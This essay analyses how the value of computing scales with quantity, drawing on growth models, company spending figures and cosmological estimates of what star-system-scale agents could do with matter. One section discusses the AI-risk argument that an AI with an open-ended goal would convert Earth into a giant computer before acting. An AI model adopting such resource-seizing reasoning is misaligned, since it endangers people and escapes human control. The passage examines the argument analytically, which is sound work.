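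The result depends on computing being able to expand every input that matters. Restrepo handles physical work by treating computing and energy as a single bundle that grows over time. If output also needed a fixed resource, such as land, ε would stay below 1. It would be about 0.9, for example, if a tenth of income always went to land.

Returns become superlinear when part of the computing stock is used for scientific research that improves the methods the rest uses. In the long run, output is then proportional to computing raised to the power 1 + 1/β. Restrepo assumes that parallel research is never wasted. If some of it is duplicated, the exponent ε is 1 + λ/β, or about 1.25 to 1.32 based on estimates of 0.25 to 0.32 for λ/β in the US economy. Doubling computing would then eventually multiply output by about 2.4 or 2.5, but only after technology had caught up with the larger research effort.

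Restrepo also calculates the share of computing that should go to science. It is 1/(1 + β) for a very patient planner who values equal percentage gains in consumption equally. This is the same rule as for dividing a fixed endowment, with 1/β as the exponent for science. If 1/β is between 0.25 and 0.32, science gets 20% to 24% of the computing.

Growth in this model is fast but steady, because Restrepo assumes that computing grows at a constant rate regardless of output. If the economy instead spent a fixed share of its output on new machines at a constant price, more output would mean more machines, which would produce still more output, and growth would accelerate.

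### Reinvesting what computing earns

Reinvestment makes a machine worth more than its own earnings, because those earnings can buy further machines. Suppose the forecasting firm has 1,000 machines that earn $10 million a year, and spends all of it on new machines at $20,000 each. It adds machines at a rate of 500 a year to begin with. If machines never wear out and cost nothing to run, the firm's future depends on ε:

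| ε | Machines after 5 years | Machines after 9 years | Extra machines after 9 years from owning one more today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5,100 | 10,600 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 9,300 | 41,000 | 28 |
| 1 | 12,200 | 90,000 | 90 |
| 1.2 | 32,000 | 100 million | 1 million |

With an ε of 1.2, the number of machines would become infinite after ten years, so some other limit would have to stop the growth before then. The last column shows why the firm's choice today depends on the whole future path. Most of the benefit of adding a machine now comes from machines the firm would buy years later, so to value it, the firm must know how long its returns will hold up.

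Falling prices give firms a reason to delay buying computers. If the computation a dollar buys grows 1.37-fold a year, as Hao and Merrill assume, a $20,000 machine loses about $5,400 of its value in the first year. A firm that would earn only $5,000 from the machine that year should wait, while one that would earn $10,000 should buy now.

Epoch AI models an economy in which AI systems make computer chips and use all the chips they make. Half of the chips train models and half run them, α is 1, and chips never wear out. Under the model's equations, if the number of chips takes a year to double the first time, the next three doublings take about 7, 5 and 3 months, and the number becomes infinite after three years. Each doubling of chips multiplies the growth rate by a factor that approaches 1.4, rather than the factor of 2 that Epoch AI describes, because total training accumulates over time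 and lags behind the number of chips.

Real economies have many sectors, and progress in one can speed up another. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) derive a general condition for this case. Growth accelerates if two kinds of feedback together outweigh the diminishing returns to research. One is technological, as when better software helps engineers design better chips. The other is economic, because higher output pays for more research.

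For example, suppose a company accumulates software and chips. For either to grow exponentially at a steady rate, the amount added each month must rise by 1% when its level rises by 1%. Suppose that 1% better software speeds up software improvement by only 0.8%, and 1% more chips raises earnings, and therefore chip purchases, by only 0.6%. These responses fall short of the required 1% by 0.2 and 0.4 percentage points, so each growth rate would decline if software and chips each grew alone.

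But better software also raises earnings, and more chips also speed up software research. If 1% more of either one increases additions to the other by 0.3%, growth accelerates, because the product of the two cross effects (0.09) exceeds the product of the two shortfalls (0.08). If the cross effects are 0.25 each, their product is 0.0625 and growth slows. Growth may therefore accelerate even at a company whose ε is well below 1, and modest changes in the cross effects can reverse the result.

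In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues find that fully automating software research, with only 5% automation in other sectors, leads to a singularity within six years. The result holds despite bottlenecks if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. It is consistent with Trammell and Korinek's review of economic models, which concludes that automating production would greatly raise growth even without automated research, while automating research alone may not be enough. However, Trammell's ceiling on parallel research could delay the singularity.

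Acceleration can also be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI improves one part of a process until another part becomes the bottleneck. By Amdahl's law, further improvements to the first part then barely speed up the whole process. A buyer who measured ε during such a spurt would greatly overestimate the return on its next purchase.

### Which limit binds first

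An agent can estimate when each input will run short from how many machines the input could support today and how fast it is growing:

years left = ln(machines it could support ÷ machines owned) / (ln(1 + growth of machines) − ln(1 + growth of input))

Suppose the forecasting firm plans to add 50% more machines every year:

| Input | Machines it could support, relative to today's stock | Growth per year | Years until it runs short |
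|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1.5 times | 40% | 5.9 |
| Weather observations | 4 times | 10% | 4.5 |
| Customers | 2 times | 20% | 3.1 |

Electricity has the least spare capacity of the inputs, but it runs short last because its supply grows almost as fast as the firm. The firm runs short of customers first, so it should look for new markets before it negotiates for more power.

The inputs that limit returns depend on who is buying the computing capital. A small firm can hire engineers away from other firms and buy electricity at the market price, so neither may ever limit it, but a whole economy has to train the engineers and build the power stations.

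When nobody knows how many machines an input could support, it can help to look at how spending responds to cheaper computing. If computing's share of the budget rises as its price falls, the agent can probably substitute computing for other inputs easily. If the share falls, other inputs are probably limiting the agent. Whitfill and Wu's results show that the answer can reverse if the agent needs experiments that keep getting larger.

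The other sign comes from Restrepo, who distinguishes periods when computing limits automation from periods when algorithms do. If people still do some work only because running an AI that could do it costs too much, computing is the limit and more machines would be useful immediately. If companies automate each kind of work as soon as AI can do it, algorithms are the limit and better ones would help more.

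For AI research itself, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* provides a way to calculate how much more chips would add. In its model, ε for research output depends on the share of research tasks AI can do and on how much AI labour the company has relative to human labour. With its value of 0.61 for σ, the model gives:

| Share of tasks AI can do | ε with 10 times as much AI as human labour | ε with 100 times as much |
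|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| 90% | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| 99% | 0.91 | 0.99 |

If AI can do only half of the tasks, a company with plenty of AI labour gains almost nothing from more chips. If AI can do 99% of them, returns are close to linear before counting any losses from duplicated work.

The paper then compares how fast the two limits are rising. It infers the share of research tasks that AI can do from the length of task that AI models can complete, and estimates that each doubling of that length automates about 60% of the remaining human research work. At its central values, and with hardware fixed, the limit that the remaining human tasks place on research rises about twentyfold a year, while the AI labour that each chip supplies rises only about 2.5-fold. AI labour was the slower-growing limit in 80% of the paper's simulations.

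If that is right, AI companies are more likely to run short of AI labour than of tasks AI can do. Adding chips would then relieve the shortage directly, because doubling the number of chips supplies as much AI labour as doubling their efficiency. But the model includes only the chips that run AI researchers, not those needed for experiments and training. A company should therefore check how long its researchers already wait for experiments before it buys chips to run more researchers.

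## Agents with the resources of a star system or more

A company runs AI researchers for what they produce, but an agent that controlled a star system might also want some computations for their own sake, such as running happy minds. Philosophers would call running those minds final computation, and would call planning, research and defence instrumental computation. The agent might turn nearly all of its matter into computers or hardly any of it, depending on whether it wants final computation.

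The philosopher Nick Bostrom estimates that the matter and energy within reach of a spacefaring humanity could support at least about 10^85 operations, according to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's notes on his book *Superintelligence*. He calls these resources the cosmic endowment. They would be enough to run 10^58 emulated human lives, at about 10^27 operations each.

### Computation wanted for its own sake

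If an agent values every life equally, twice as many lives are worth twice as much, and ε stays at 1 however many lives there are. The agent should then acquire any matter that could support more lives than the resources used to reach it could. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that a supercluster of galaxies contains 3.3 × 10^47 kilograms of matter of all kinds, and that probes travelling at 99% of the speed of light could reach 2.3 × 10^52 kilograms. This agent could therefore increase the value it creates about 69,000-fold by expanding beyond its supercluster. The ratio is the same if only stars are counted, so it holds even if dark matter and thin gas are useless.

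Other values need only a limited amount of computation. An agent that wanted 10^15 good lives and nothing more would need 10^42 operations, or one part in 10^43 of Bostrom's endowment. Beyond that, ε is zero. Sandberg and colleagues suggest that civilisations with such values might be common and not expand, though they consider this risky if more expansive civilisations exist. An agent that had all the lives it wanted could still want more machines, but only to protect what it has.

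An agent may also value a copy of an existing mind less than a new one. If exact copies are worthless but all other minds count fully, returns can stay linear, because 193 yes-or-no differences are enough to distinguish 10^58 minds. Discounting similar minds as well lowers returns more. For example, if the nth mind of a given kind adds 1/√n as much value as the first, and the number of kinds is fixed, total value grows only as the square root of the number of minds.

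| What the agent values | ε | Value with a million star systems instead of one |
|---|---|---|
| Every life equally | 1 | × 1 million |
| Every life except exact copies | 1 | × 1 million |
| Lives, with a discount for similar ones | 0.5 | × 1,000 |
| A limited number of lives, already reached | 0 | × 1 |

The third row assumes that the agent never finds new kinds of mind worth creating. If the number of kinds grew as fast as the number of minds, returns would be linear again. Variety is thus a complementary input for this agent, and the agent may need some instrumental computation to produce new kinds.

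An agent that is unsure which values are right can hedge. Sandberg and colleagues think a civilisation might do this when it plans its expansion, since it may be unable to renegotiate the plan later. Some values can be fully satisfied with a limited amount of resources. At this scale, that amount is so small a share of the total that the agent can satisfy those values first and still have nearly all its resources left for values without a limit.

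Sandberg and colleagues also write that value may rise "possibly superlinearly" with resources, but they don't describe how, and the case for superlinear returns at this scale is weak. Value might depend on relationships. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of minds, so ε would be close to 2 if every pair could form a relationship worth having. But minds in distant galaxies could barely communicate, and each mind has limited time for others. Shared research is another possible source, as when a company trains a model once and runs many copies. It would matter less here, because Sandberg and colleagues assume that these civilisations have already mastered the laws of nature and their technological uses.

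Physics also limits how long any kind of growth can last. Sandberg and Manheim (2021), in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, argue that achievable value is finite because a finite region can store only finite information, and a being that compares two outcomes has to represent their values within that region. They also note that an agent expanding at a constant speed reaches a volume that grows with the cube of time. After 100,000 years its resources would be growing by only 0.003% a year, and even an ε of 2 would raise the growth of value to only 0.006%. An economy that grew by 2% a year for 100,000 years would become 10^860 times as large, which Sandberg and Manheim consider physically impossible.

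### How much planning is enough

An agent with an endowment R has to decide how much of it, K, to use for planning. Suppose its output is

(1 − e^(−K)) × (R − K)

The first factor is the share of the best possible plan's benefit that the agent achieves. One unit of planning achieves 63% of it, three units achieve 95%, and seven achieve 99.9%. The second factor is what remains for carrying out the plan. Output is highest where one more unit of planning adds as much as it takes away, which gives

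e^K = R − K + 1

If R is 1,000,000, K is about 13.8, so the agent spends 0.0014% of its endowment on planning. If R is a million times larger, K only doubles to 27.6. When value was proportional to K^ε, by contrast, the best share was ε/(1 + ε) for an endowment of any size. Much therefore depends on how planning improves output:

| Benefit of planning | Share on planning, R = 1,000 | R = 1 million | R = 1 trillion |
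|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − e^(−K) | 0.69% | 0.0014% | 0.000000003% |
| 1 − 1/K | 3.2% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| ln K | 16% | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| √K | 33% | 33% | 33% |

For the first two benefits, which have an upper limit, the best share falls rapidly towards zero as the endowment grows. For the logarithm, which has no upper limit, the best share still falls, but much more slowly, and it stays constant only if ε stays constant.

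The share that should go to planning also depends on how much of the endowment one unit of planning uses. If it used 1%, R would be only 100 and the agent should devote 4.6% of its endowment to planning. The share is therefore small only if good plans take few resources compared with what the agent owns. This seems likely if the agent can solve an engineering problem once and use the solution in every star system, and less likely if every star system needs its own plan.

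An agent that doesn't know which curve applies should err towards too much planning. Suppose R is a million. If the agent spends a third of it on planning when 14 units would be enough, it loses a third of its possible output. If it spends 14 units when the benefit grows as √K, it loses 99%. It can reduce both risks by starting small and expanding its planning as long as the plans keep improving.

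### Whether an AI would turn Earth into a computer first

Some writers on AI risk expect an AI to use far more than a small fraction of the endowment for instrumental computation. They argue that an AI with almost any open-ended goal, such as making as many copies of some object as possible, would first turn Earth into a giant computer. It would want the best plan for the whole reachable universe before it made anything, and it could never be sure that no rival was smarter. It would therefore keep adding computers until more intelligence no longer increased its expected output, which might take millions of years.

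This argument is about what the AI does first, whereas the table shows how it divides its endowment. The formula assumes that matter used for planning can't later be used for production. If the AI could later take its computers apart and reuse the atoms, a long period of planning would mainly use up time and energy. The loss from delay can be small. If the volume an agent reaches grows with the cube of time, launching its probes 1,000 years late reduces the volume reached after 100,000 years by 3%, but reduces the volume reached after a billion years by only 0.0003%.

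An AI that loses little by waiting still needs a reason to build a planet-sized computer. If a few large data centres could find a plan with 99.9999% of the best plan's benefit, the rest of the planet would only help the AI finish sooner, and converting the planet would take time. The argument for building one depends on planning having high returns even at the scale of a planet, which nobody has shown. An AI that discounts the future or has a limited goal would also have less reason to wait.

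The possibility of a rival is the stronger part of the argument. Sandberg and colleagues reason that two mature civilisations that met would have nearly equal resources. In the simplest contest formula, with m = 1, two equal rivals each spend a quarter of the prize's value, however large the prize. The share of an endowment spent on defence may therefore never approach zero, although much of it might go to weapons or fuel instead of computers.

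Sandberg and colleagues mention defences that need fewer resources. If an invader wants only a civilisation's resources, the civilisation could make invasion pointless by being ready to destroy them. The expansion of the universe will also eventually carry clusters of galaxies too far apart for anyone to travel between them.

### What the speed of light allows

A larger computer takes longer to send messages from one side to the other. In Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, the limit for a human-like mind running at normal speed is about 30,000 kilometres. Light crosses that distance in a tenth of a second, about the time in which a human brain acts as a whole. A larger mind of this kind would have to think more slowly:

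| Size of the mind | Time for a message to cross | Slowdown compared with a human |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 kilometres | 0.1 seconds | none |
| Earth's orbit | 17 minutes | 10,000 times |
| The Milky Way | 100,000 years | 3 × 10^13 times |
| A supercluster | 326 million years | 10^17 times |

The speed of light lowers the returns to any computation that has to combine results from all of an agent's computers, because messages between distant computers take a long time to arrive. Separate happy minds don't need such messages, so the returns to running more of them stay linear.

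The two uses can even call for different hardware around the same star. Sandberg considers a shell of computers that surrounds the Sun and uses all of its light. A larger shell is colder, so each operation uses less energy, but if the shell is too cold, little of the light's energy can do useful work. Total computation is greatest at a radius of 629 light-hours. By Sandberg's formula, a shell of that size could do about 33 times as much irreversible computation as one at Earth's distance from the Sun, but messages would take about 4,500 times as long to cross it. An agent running separate minds might accept the delay in return for more computation, while a planner that needed to combine its results quickly would prefer the smaller, hotter shell. Sandberg considers the larger shell impractical because of the material it would need.

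Bostrom distinguishes speed superintelligence from collective superintelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, the same reading group's notes on an earlier chapter, explains that a speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that work together, and is best at tasks that split into parts. The notes give the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person sped up tenfold would find it in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching at once would find it only slightly sooner than one person would.

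Extra hardware can make a mind faster as long as the hardware fits close together and the mind divides well among processors. Signals take years to travel between stars, so matter around another star can't speed up a mind here and can only host other minds. An agent that grows beyond one star system therefore gains collective intelligence, and its returns to planning depend on the same factors as those of a team of AI agents, such as whether members can share results that others can check.

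Planning in advance avoids some of the delay. *Superintelligence 5* points out that a large retailer can react to a shoplifter as fast as one person can, because an employee is already there, following procedures that the company may have taken months to develop. A civilisation could likewise work out detailed plans in one place and send them with its probes. Sandberg describes a similar division within the human brain, where fast, simple systems handle most actions and slower ones intervene when needed. He suggests that much larger minds could add more levels.

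Delay also matters less to an agent with no deadline. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that a civilisation spread across a supercluster could take 10^25 steps in the 10^34 years before proton decay might destroy its hardware, even if it had to update its whole state at every step.

Permanent separation is a harder limit, because galaxies that gravity doesn't hold together will drift out of contact as the universe expands. An agent that values only knowledge shared across its whole civilisation gains little from settling beyond the largest cluster it can keep together, while one that values separate happy minds loses nothing. The first agent could try to bring matter home instead. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that it could collect up to about 2,700 times the mass of its own supercluster, but would use up more than 90% of the reachable mass in doing so. It would collect about a hundred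 times less if dark matter and thin gas could not power the journey.

### Whether to wait for a colder universe

Sandberg and colleagues begin their argument for waiting with Landauer's principle. Erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of the surroundings. Computers can in principle do most of their work reversibly, without releasing this heat, but they still have to erase bits to correct errors and clear memory. The radiation that fills space is now at about 3 kelvin. In about 1.4 trillion years, the expansion of the universe will have cooled the surroundings to their lowest possible temperature, around 2.7 × 10^−30 kelvin. Each joule of energy could then be used to erase about 10^30 times as many bits as today.

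With a gain that large, the mass of Earth alone, converted to energy in the far future, could power more computation than burning the whole observable universe now. Sandberg and colleagues therefore propose that early civilisations may have gathered resources and gone dormant, which would explain why nobody has seen any. They call this aestivation, after the summer dormancy of some animals. The gain might be smaller, because below about 10^−8 kelvin, a temperature the cosmic background will reach in about 270 billion years, quantum effects replace heat as the main source of errors. Starting to compute then would still give about 300 million times as many erasures per joule as today.

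Waiting makes sense only for an agent that is very patient and very secure. A gain of 10^30 over 1.4 trillion years is about 5% per billion years, so an agent with linear values should wait only if its chance of losing its resources is below about one in 20 billion each year. In response to such worries, Sandberg and colleagues argue that a mature civilisation would have removed most threats and left machines on guard. Its members could also pause their minds so that the wait would seem to take no time. An agent with limited values has little reason to wait, since it can probably get all it wants now.

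A computer would also get more erasures from a fixed store of energy by running slowly, because running fast heats it above the background temperature. Sandberg and colleagues find that the total number of erasures is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the power used, so running at a sixteenth of the power doubles the total.

### The objection from thermodynamics

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on ‘The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi’s paradox’*, reject the claim that an agent loses by starting now. They argue that the scarce resource is negentropy, not energy. Entropy measures disorder, and a system's negentropy is the gap between its current entropy and the maximum possible with the same energy. An agent can use one bit of negentropy to erase one bit of error at any temperature.

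In the first model, waiting for the background radiation to cool does help. A computer's memory fills with random errors. A store of energy can do the work of erasing them but can't absorb any entropy, so all the entropy has to go into the background radiation. Each erasure then takes kT ln 2 of work, where T is the temperature of the radiation, so the same stored energy erases more errors when the background is colder.

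The real universe is different because it is full of objects that can still absorb entropy. Suppose an agent has two equal bodies, one at 400 kelvin and one at 100. An engine running between them can power the erasure of errors and push the resulting entropy into the colder body, until both are at 250 kelvin. The entropy of the pair rises by

C × ln(250² / (400 × 100)) = 0.45C

where C is the heat capacity of each body. Dividing this by k ln 2 gives the number of bits the agent can erase. The temperature of the background appears nowhere in the calculation, and no heat has left the two bodies, so the agent has given up nothing it could have used later.

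Bennett and colleagues conclude that waiting gives a civilisation no advantage until two conditions hold. It must control all the matter it can reach, well enough to keep that matter's negentropy from going to waste. It must also have used up that negentropy, so that everything it owns is at a single temperature. Today's universe, with hot stars in cold space, is far from that state. Negentropy is lost whenever a star's light goes unused, so a civilisation has a reason to act early.

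Once everything the agent owns is at one temperature, the only difference left to exploit is between its own matter and the colder background. From a body at temperature T_R, it can erase

(C / (k ln 2)) × (T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T))

bits when the background is at T. For a body at 300 kelvin, the results in units of C/(k ln 2) are:

| Background temperature when the agent starts | Bits it can erase |
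|---|---|
| 3 kelvin | 94 |
| 0.003 kelvin | about 100,000 |
| 2.7 × 10^−30 kelvin | about 10^32 |

An agent that starts at 3 kelvin and then takes advantage of each further small drop in temperature gains almost nothing after the first 94, because its body is never much warmer than the background. At this stage, waiting multiplies the total by about 10^30.

Even then, according to Bennett and colleagues, the agent could continue without waiting. It could build a large insulated box, trap some of the present background radiation in it, and use that as its cold body. It could repeat this until it ran out of matter to build boxes from, and waiting would help only after that. The cooling of the universe is therefore another reason to take control of matter early, even matter with no useful energy of its own.

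Sandberg confirmed that Bennett and colleagues had summarised the aestivation argument fairly, but this doesn't mean he accepted their objection. The original paper had considered using ordered reservoirs other than energy to erase bits, but noted that making one takes work unless nature provides it. Bennett and colleagues answer that nature already provides such reservoirs in ordinary temperature differences. A defender of waiting could say that no box insulates perfectly, so some heat from early activity would escape for good. Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that they did not deal with the limits of insulation, or with how slowly matter exchanges heat with such thin radiation, and that a more realistic model might undermine both sides' conclusions.

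The objection is a convincing reason not to sit idle now, but most computation could still happen later. An agent that uses its negentropy today and keeps its heat can still exploit the cold background later, and the table suggests that this last stage could provide nearly all of its erasures. For an agent with linear values, the best plan may be to gather matter and start computing at once, while keeping its heat for the very long run.

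In *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active*, Hanson adds that this early activity might be slow. An operation given twice as long uses roughly half as much negentropy, so an agent short of negentropy should start its computers as soon as possible but run them slowly. It would also need to stay active enough to notice and respond to an attack.

An agent also has reason to plan early, because a plan is useless once the chance to act on it has gone. In a LessWrong discussion, *In physical eschatology, is aestivation a sound strategy?*, one participant argues that a future AI may need its results soon in order to influence the fate of the universe. Another replies that one star system provides enormous computing power, and that more may be unnecessary to work out how the universe will end and how best to control it. If so, an agent could finish most of its planning long before its probes reached another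 galaxy, and the rest of its computers would be useful mainly for running minds or guarding against rivals.

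## A complete estimate and how to check it

Whatever an agent wants computers for, it usually has to order them before it knows ε. Suppose a machine costs $1,000 a year and a single machine would produce $10,000 of value, so that c is 1 and A is 10 in thousands of dollars. The agent considers exponents of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 equally likely. The formula for the best stock gives:

| ε | Best number of machines | Yearly profit at that number |
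|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5 | $11,000 |
| 0.6 | 88 | $59,000 |
| 0.9 | 3.5 billion | $387 billion |

The average of the three stocks is about 1.2 billion machines. But an agent that must commit to one order should buy only about 75,000. If it ordered 1.2 billion, it would lose about $680 billion a year on average.

The gap arises because the agent pays for the machines in all three cases, but a very large order is worth much in only one. One more machine in such an order is therefore worth about a third of what it would be worth if the agent knew that ε was 0.9. At that exponent, dividing the value of machines by 3 divides the best stock by 3^10, which is 59,049. This reduces the best stock from 3.5 billion machines to about 59,000, and the small value of extra machines in the other two cases raises the order to 75,000. The average of the three stocks is instead the number of machines the agent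 would own on average if it could learn ε before ordering.

An order of 75,000 machines is still a gamble. It loses $75 million a year if ε is 0.3 and $67 million if ε is 0.6, and gains $169 million if ε is 0.9. The best order also depends heavily on how likely the highest exponent is:

| Probability that ε is 0.9 | Best single order |
|---|---|
| 10% | 121 |
| 33% | 75,000 |
| 50% | 3.5 million |

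The rows split the remaining probability equally between exponents of 0.3 and 0.6. An agent that has to commit should devote most of its research to whether the highest exponent is realistic, because the other two hardly affect the order once the highest has a probability of at least a third.

### Buying in stages

The agent can do much better if it starts with ten machines and measures their value. They would produce about $20,000 a year if ε is 0.3, $40,000 if it is 0.6 and $79,000 if it is 0.9, so the agent could tell the three apart even with a 20% measurement error. If ε is 0.3, the agent has five machines too many, which costs it about $1,300 a year. If ε then stayed constant, the agent could buy the best number of machines in each case, and its expected profit would rise from $9 million to $129 billion a year.

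In practice, ε is unlikely to stay constant over such a range. Suppose it is 0.9 up to 1,000 machines and 0.3 beyond that. Profit is then highest at about 1,800 machines, where it is $4.2 million a year. An agent that measured an ε of 0.9 on its first ten machines and immediately ordered 3.5 billion would lose nearly all of the $3.5 trillion it spent.

An agent that multiplied its stock by ten each time would go from 1,000 machines to 10,000, where it would only break even. If it doubled to 2,000 instead, it would measure an ε of 0.3 and find that its spending was 32% of the value it got. Because that ratio is above ε, it should stop there, with a profit only about $8,000 a year below the maximum. The stages should therefore get smaller as ε approaches the ratio of spending to value.

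Buying in stages can cost more per machine. Anthropic went from a profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company mainly blamed computing bought under short-term commitments, which "currently costs significantly more" than computing under its multi-year deals.

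In the example, however, an agent that learned ε first would do better than one that committed at once, even if it paid up to 2.9 times as much for every machine. Usually it would pay the higher price only for the trial machines. Delay is a better reason to commit early than price, since a rival may take the customers or the chips in the meantime. Small trials can also be misleading when returns are superlinear at first, because losses then grow before they shrink.

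Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Of this, $69.8 billion falls due within 12 months of the end of September, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*. If all of that counted as computing costs for the year, Anthropic would need about $120 billion of revenue to keep those costs at 58 cents per dollar of revenue, as in the third quarter. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or $68 billion at a yearly rate. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that its customers can leave at any time.

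### What AI companies spend

An agent can compare its estimate with what similar buyers actually spend. The four largest buyers of data centres all publish their capital spending, and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, collects their plans for 2026 as of October:

| Company | Planned capital spending in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion |
| Google | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion |
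| Meta | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $720–740 billion |

Chang (2026) reports in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* that the total is nearly three times what it was two years earlier. In the third quarter, the four companies spent over $210 billion, 84% more than a year before.

These figures need adjusting before they can be compared with the formula. They include spending that has little to do with AI. For example, only $51 billion of Amazon's $79 billion in the third quarter went to its cloud business. They also measure additions to the stock, while the formula uses the yearly cost of the whole stock. Google says about 65% of its recent spending on technical infrastructure went to servers and networking equipment, and the rest to data centres. The servers and networking equipment generally last six years, and the data centres last seven to 40. If the data centres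 last 20 years on average, $200 billion of spending split this way adds about $25 billion a year to costs, before power and interest.

Much of this hardware serves customers other than the leading AI developers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most computing together probably used less than half. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025.

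Developers rarely publish how they divide their computing. Epoch AI has pieced together the 2025 spending of three companies, using press reports for Anthropic and stock market filings for the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate how much of the research and training budget went to the runs that produced released models:

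| Developer | Research and training, share of computing costs | Serving users, share of computing costs | Final runs, share of research and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | 60% | 40% | unknown |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | 79% | 21% | 23% |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | 95% | 5% | 12% |

The last column covers slightly different periods from the others. Most of the research and training money paid for experiments, artificial training data and models that the companies never released, as it did at OpenAI in 2024. The shares measure spending, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so the final runs probably accounted for a larger share of the computation than of the spending.

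These divisions can change quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started at 1% or less, but Cunningham and colleagues found no published figures for the share itself at any company. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs for the first nine months of 2026, $18.8 billion, combine the cost of serving customers with the cost of other uses.

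### What the spending reveals

A company that orders more machines presumably expects the last one to be worth at least its price. Cunningham and colleagues make a similar point about how companies divide research budgets. Even if a company does not pick the cheapest mix of inputs, its spending on each input reflects what it believes another unit would add.

Estimating ε from spending is much harder. Capital spending nearly tripled in two years. At constant machine prices and with an ε of 0.3, companies would triple their spending on the optimal stock of machines if they came to expect 116% more value from a given stock. The required increase in expected value falls to 73% with an ε of 0.5 and 12% with an ε of 0.9. Total spending alone can't identify ε, because the same rise could come from a large improvement with low returns or a small one with high returns.

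Estimating α from how developers divide their computing has a similar problem. Under the earlier rule for dividing chips between training and running a model, the ratio of training to running equals α. If all research counts as training, α is 1.5 at Anthropic, 3.7 at MiniMax and 20 at Z.ai. An α of 20 would mean that ten times as much training could cut the computation per answer by a factor of 10^20, which no developer believes. Z.ai's ratio is more likely high because it was preparing models for customers it did not yet have.

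The spending rule can be very misleading for a growing company. Anthropic spent $2.51 on computing for every dollar of revenue at the start of 2025 and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026 (Parekh 2026, *AI*). If each ratio equalled ε, the company's returns would have gone from strongly superlinear to sublinear in just over a year.

Comparing growth rates doesn't solve the problem. In the year to the second quarter of 2026, revenue rose 1,368% and computing costs rose 300%, which implies an exponent of 1.9. From the second quarter to the third, revenue rose 47% and computing costs rose about 78%, which implies 0.67. Neither is a good estimate of ε, because better models and new products raised the value of each machine over the year, and expensive short-term contracts then made costs grow faster than the number of machines. Better software can also let existing machines do more. According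 to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold.

Expected growth can make returns look superlinear when they are not. Suppose a company has an ε of 0.5 and currently spends half of the value it gets. If it expects A to double, it should own four times as many machines, which will produce four times as much value. Its new spending will be half of that future value, or twice the current value. An economist who divided the new spending by the current value would estimate an ε of 2.

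Cunningham and colleagues note that AI developers finance their budgets largely from outside investment rather than revenue. OpenAI had revenue of $13.1 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which relies on press reports of OpenAI's audited accounts. Spending at that level reflects what investors expect at least as much as what more computing currently earns.

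Rivalry also raises spending. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's filing for its planned share sale as a claim that its business will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve recursive self-improvement. When equally matched rivals all buy more machines, their gains over each other largely cancel out, so the companies' spending may overstate the returns that the industry as a whole could expect from expanding.

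Shortages have the opposite effect, because companies can't buy everything they want. Microsoft cut its planned 2026 spending by $5 billion after suppliers delivered capacity late. Its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeded supply (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*).

Finally, the companies may be wrong. If they all rely on the same mistaken forecast, their spending will look consistent until demand falls short of it. Agreement with other buyers is therefore weaker evidence for an estimate than a measurement of the agent's own returns.

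### Comparing a model with the figures

Hao and Merrill's model of a developer is one way to separate what is worth paying for from what companies actually pay. The developer has no competitors, and each customer buys only if quality is above a certain level. The number γ describes how quickly better quality attracts demand. At γ = −1, the highest price customers will pay rises in proportion to quality, and at γ = 0 it rises only with the logarithm of quality.

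Hao and Merrill find that the actual fivefold yearly growth in training computation is profitable only if γ is about −0.77 or lower. For high-quality models, the highest price must then rise at least as fast as quality to the power 0.77. Because hardware is getting cheaper, fivefold growth in computation takes only 3.65-fold growth in spending, so the same formula requires a power of only 0.62.

Their separate limit of 4.1-fold for logarithmic demand, which would also allow current spending growth, is probably too high. At γ = −0.01, demand is almost logarithmic, but the general formula allows spending to grow only about 1.4-fold a year. Current growth is therefore easier to justify if developers expect customers to pay a lot more for better models.

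If hardware stopped getting cheaper, dollars and computation would grow at the same rate, and Hao and Merrill's limits would fall to between threefold and just under fivefold. Fivefold growth would then be too fast in every version of their model.

The model also implies a level of training spending that we can compare with actual budgets. In the version where the highest price rises in proportion to quality, the company's earnings before training costs grow roughly with the square of quality, because it sells more text at a higher price. Quality grows as model size to the power 0.3, so earnings grow as size to the power 0.6. Training costs grow as size to the power 2, and dividing 0.6 by 2 gives an ε of 0.3. The company should therefore spend about 30% of these earnings on training, and somewhat less if running larger models is expensive.

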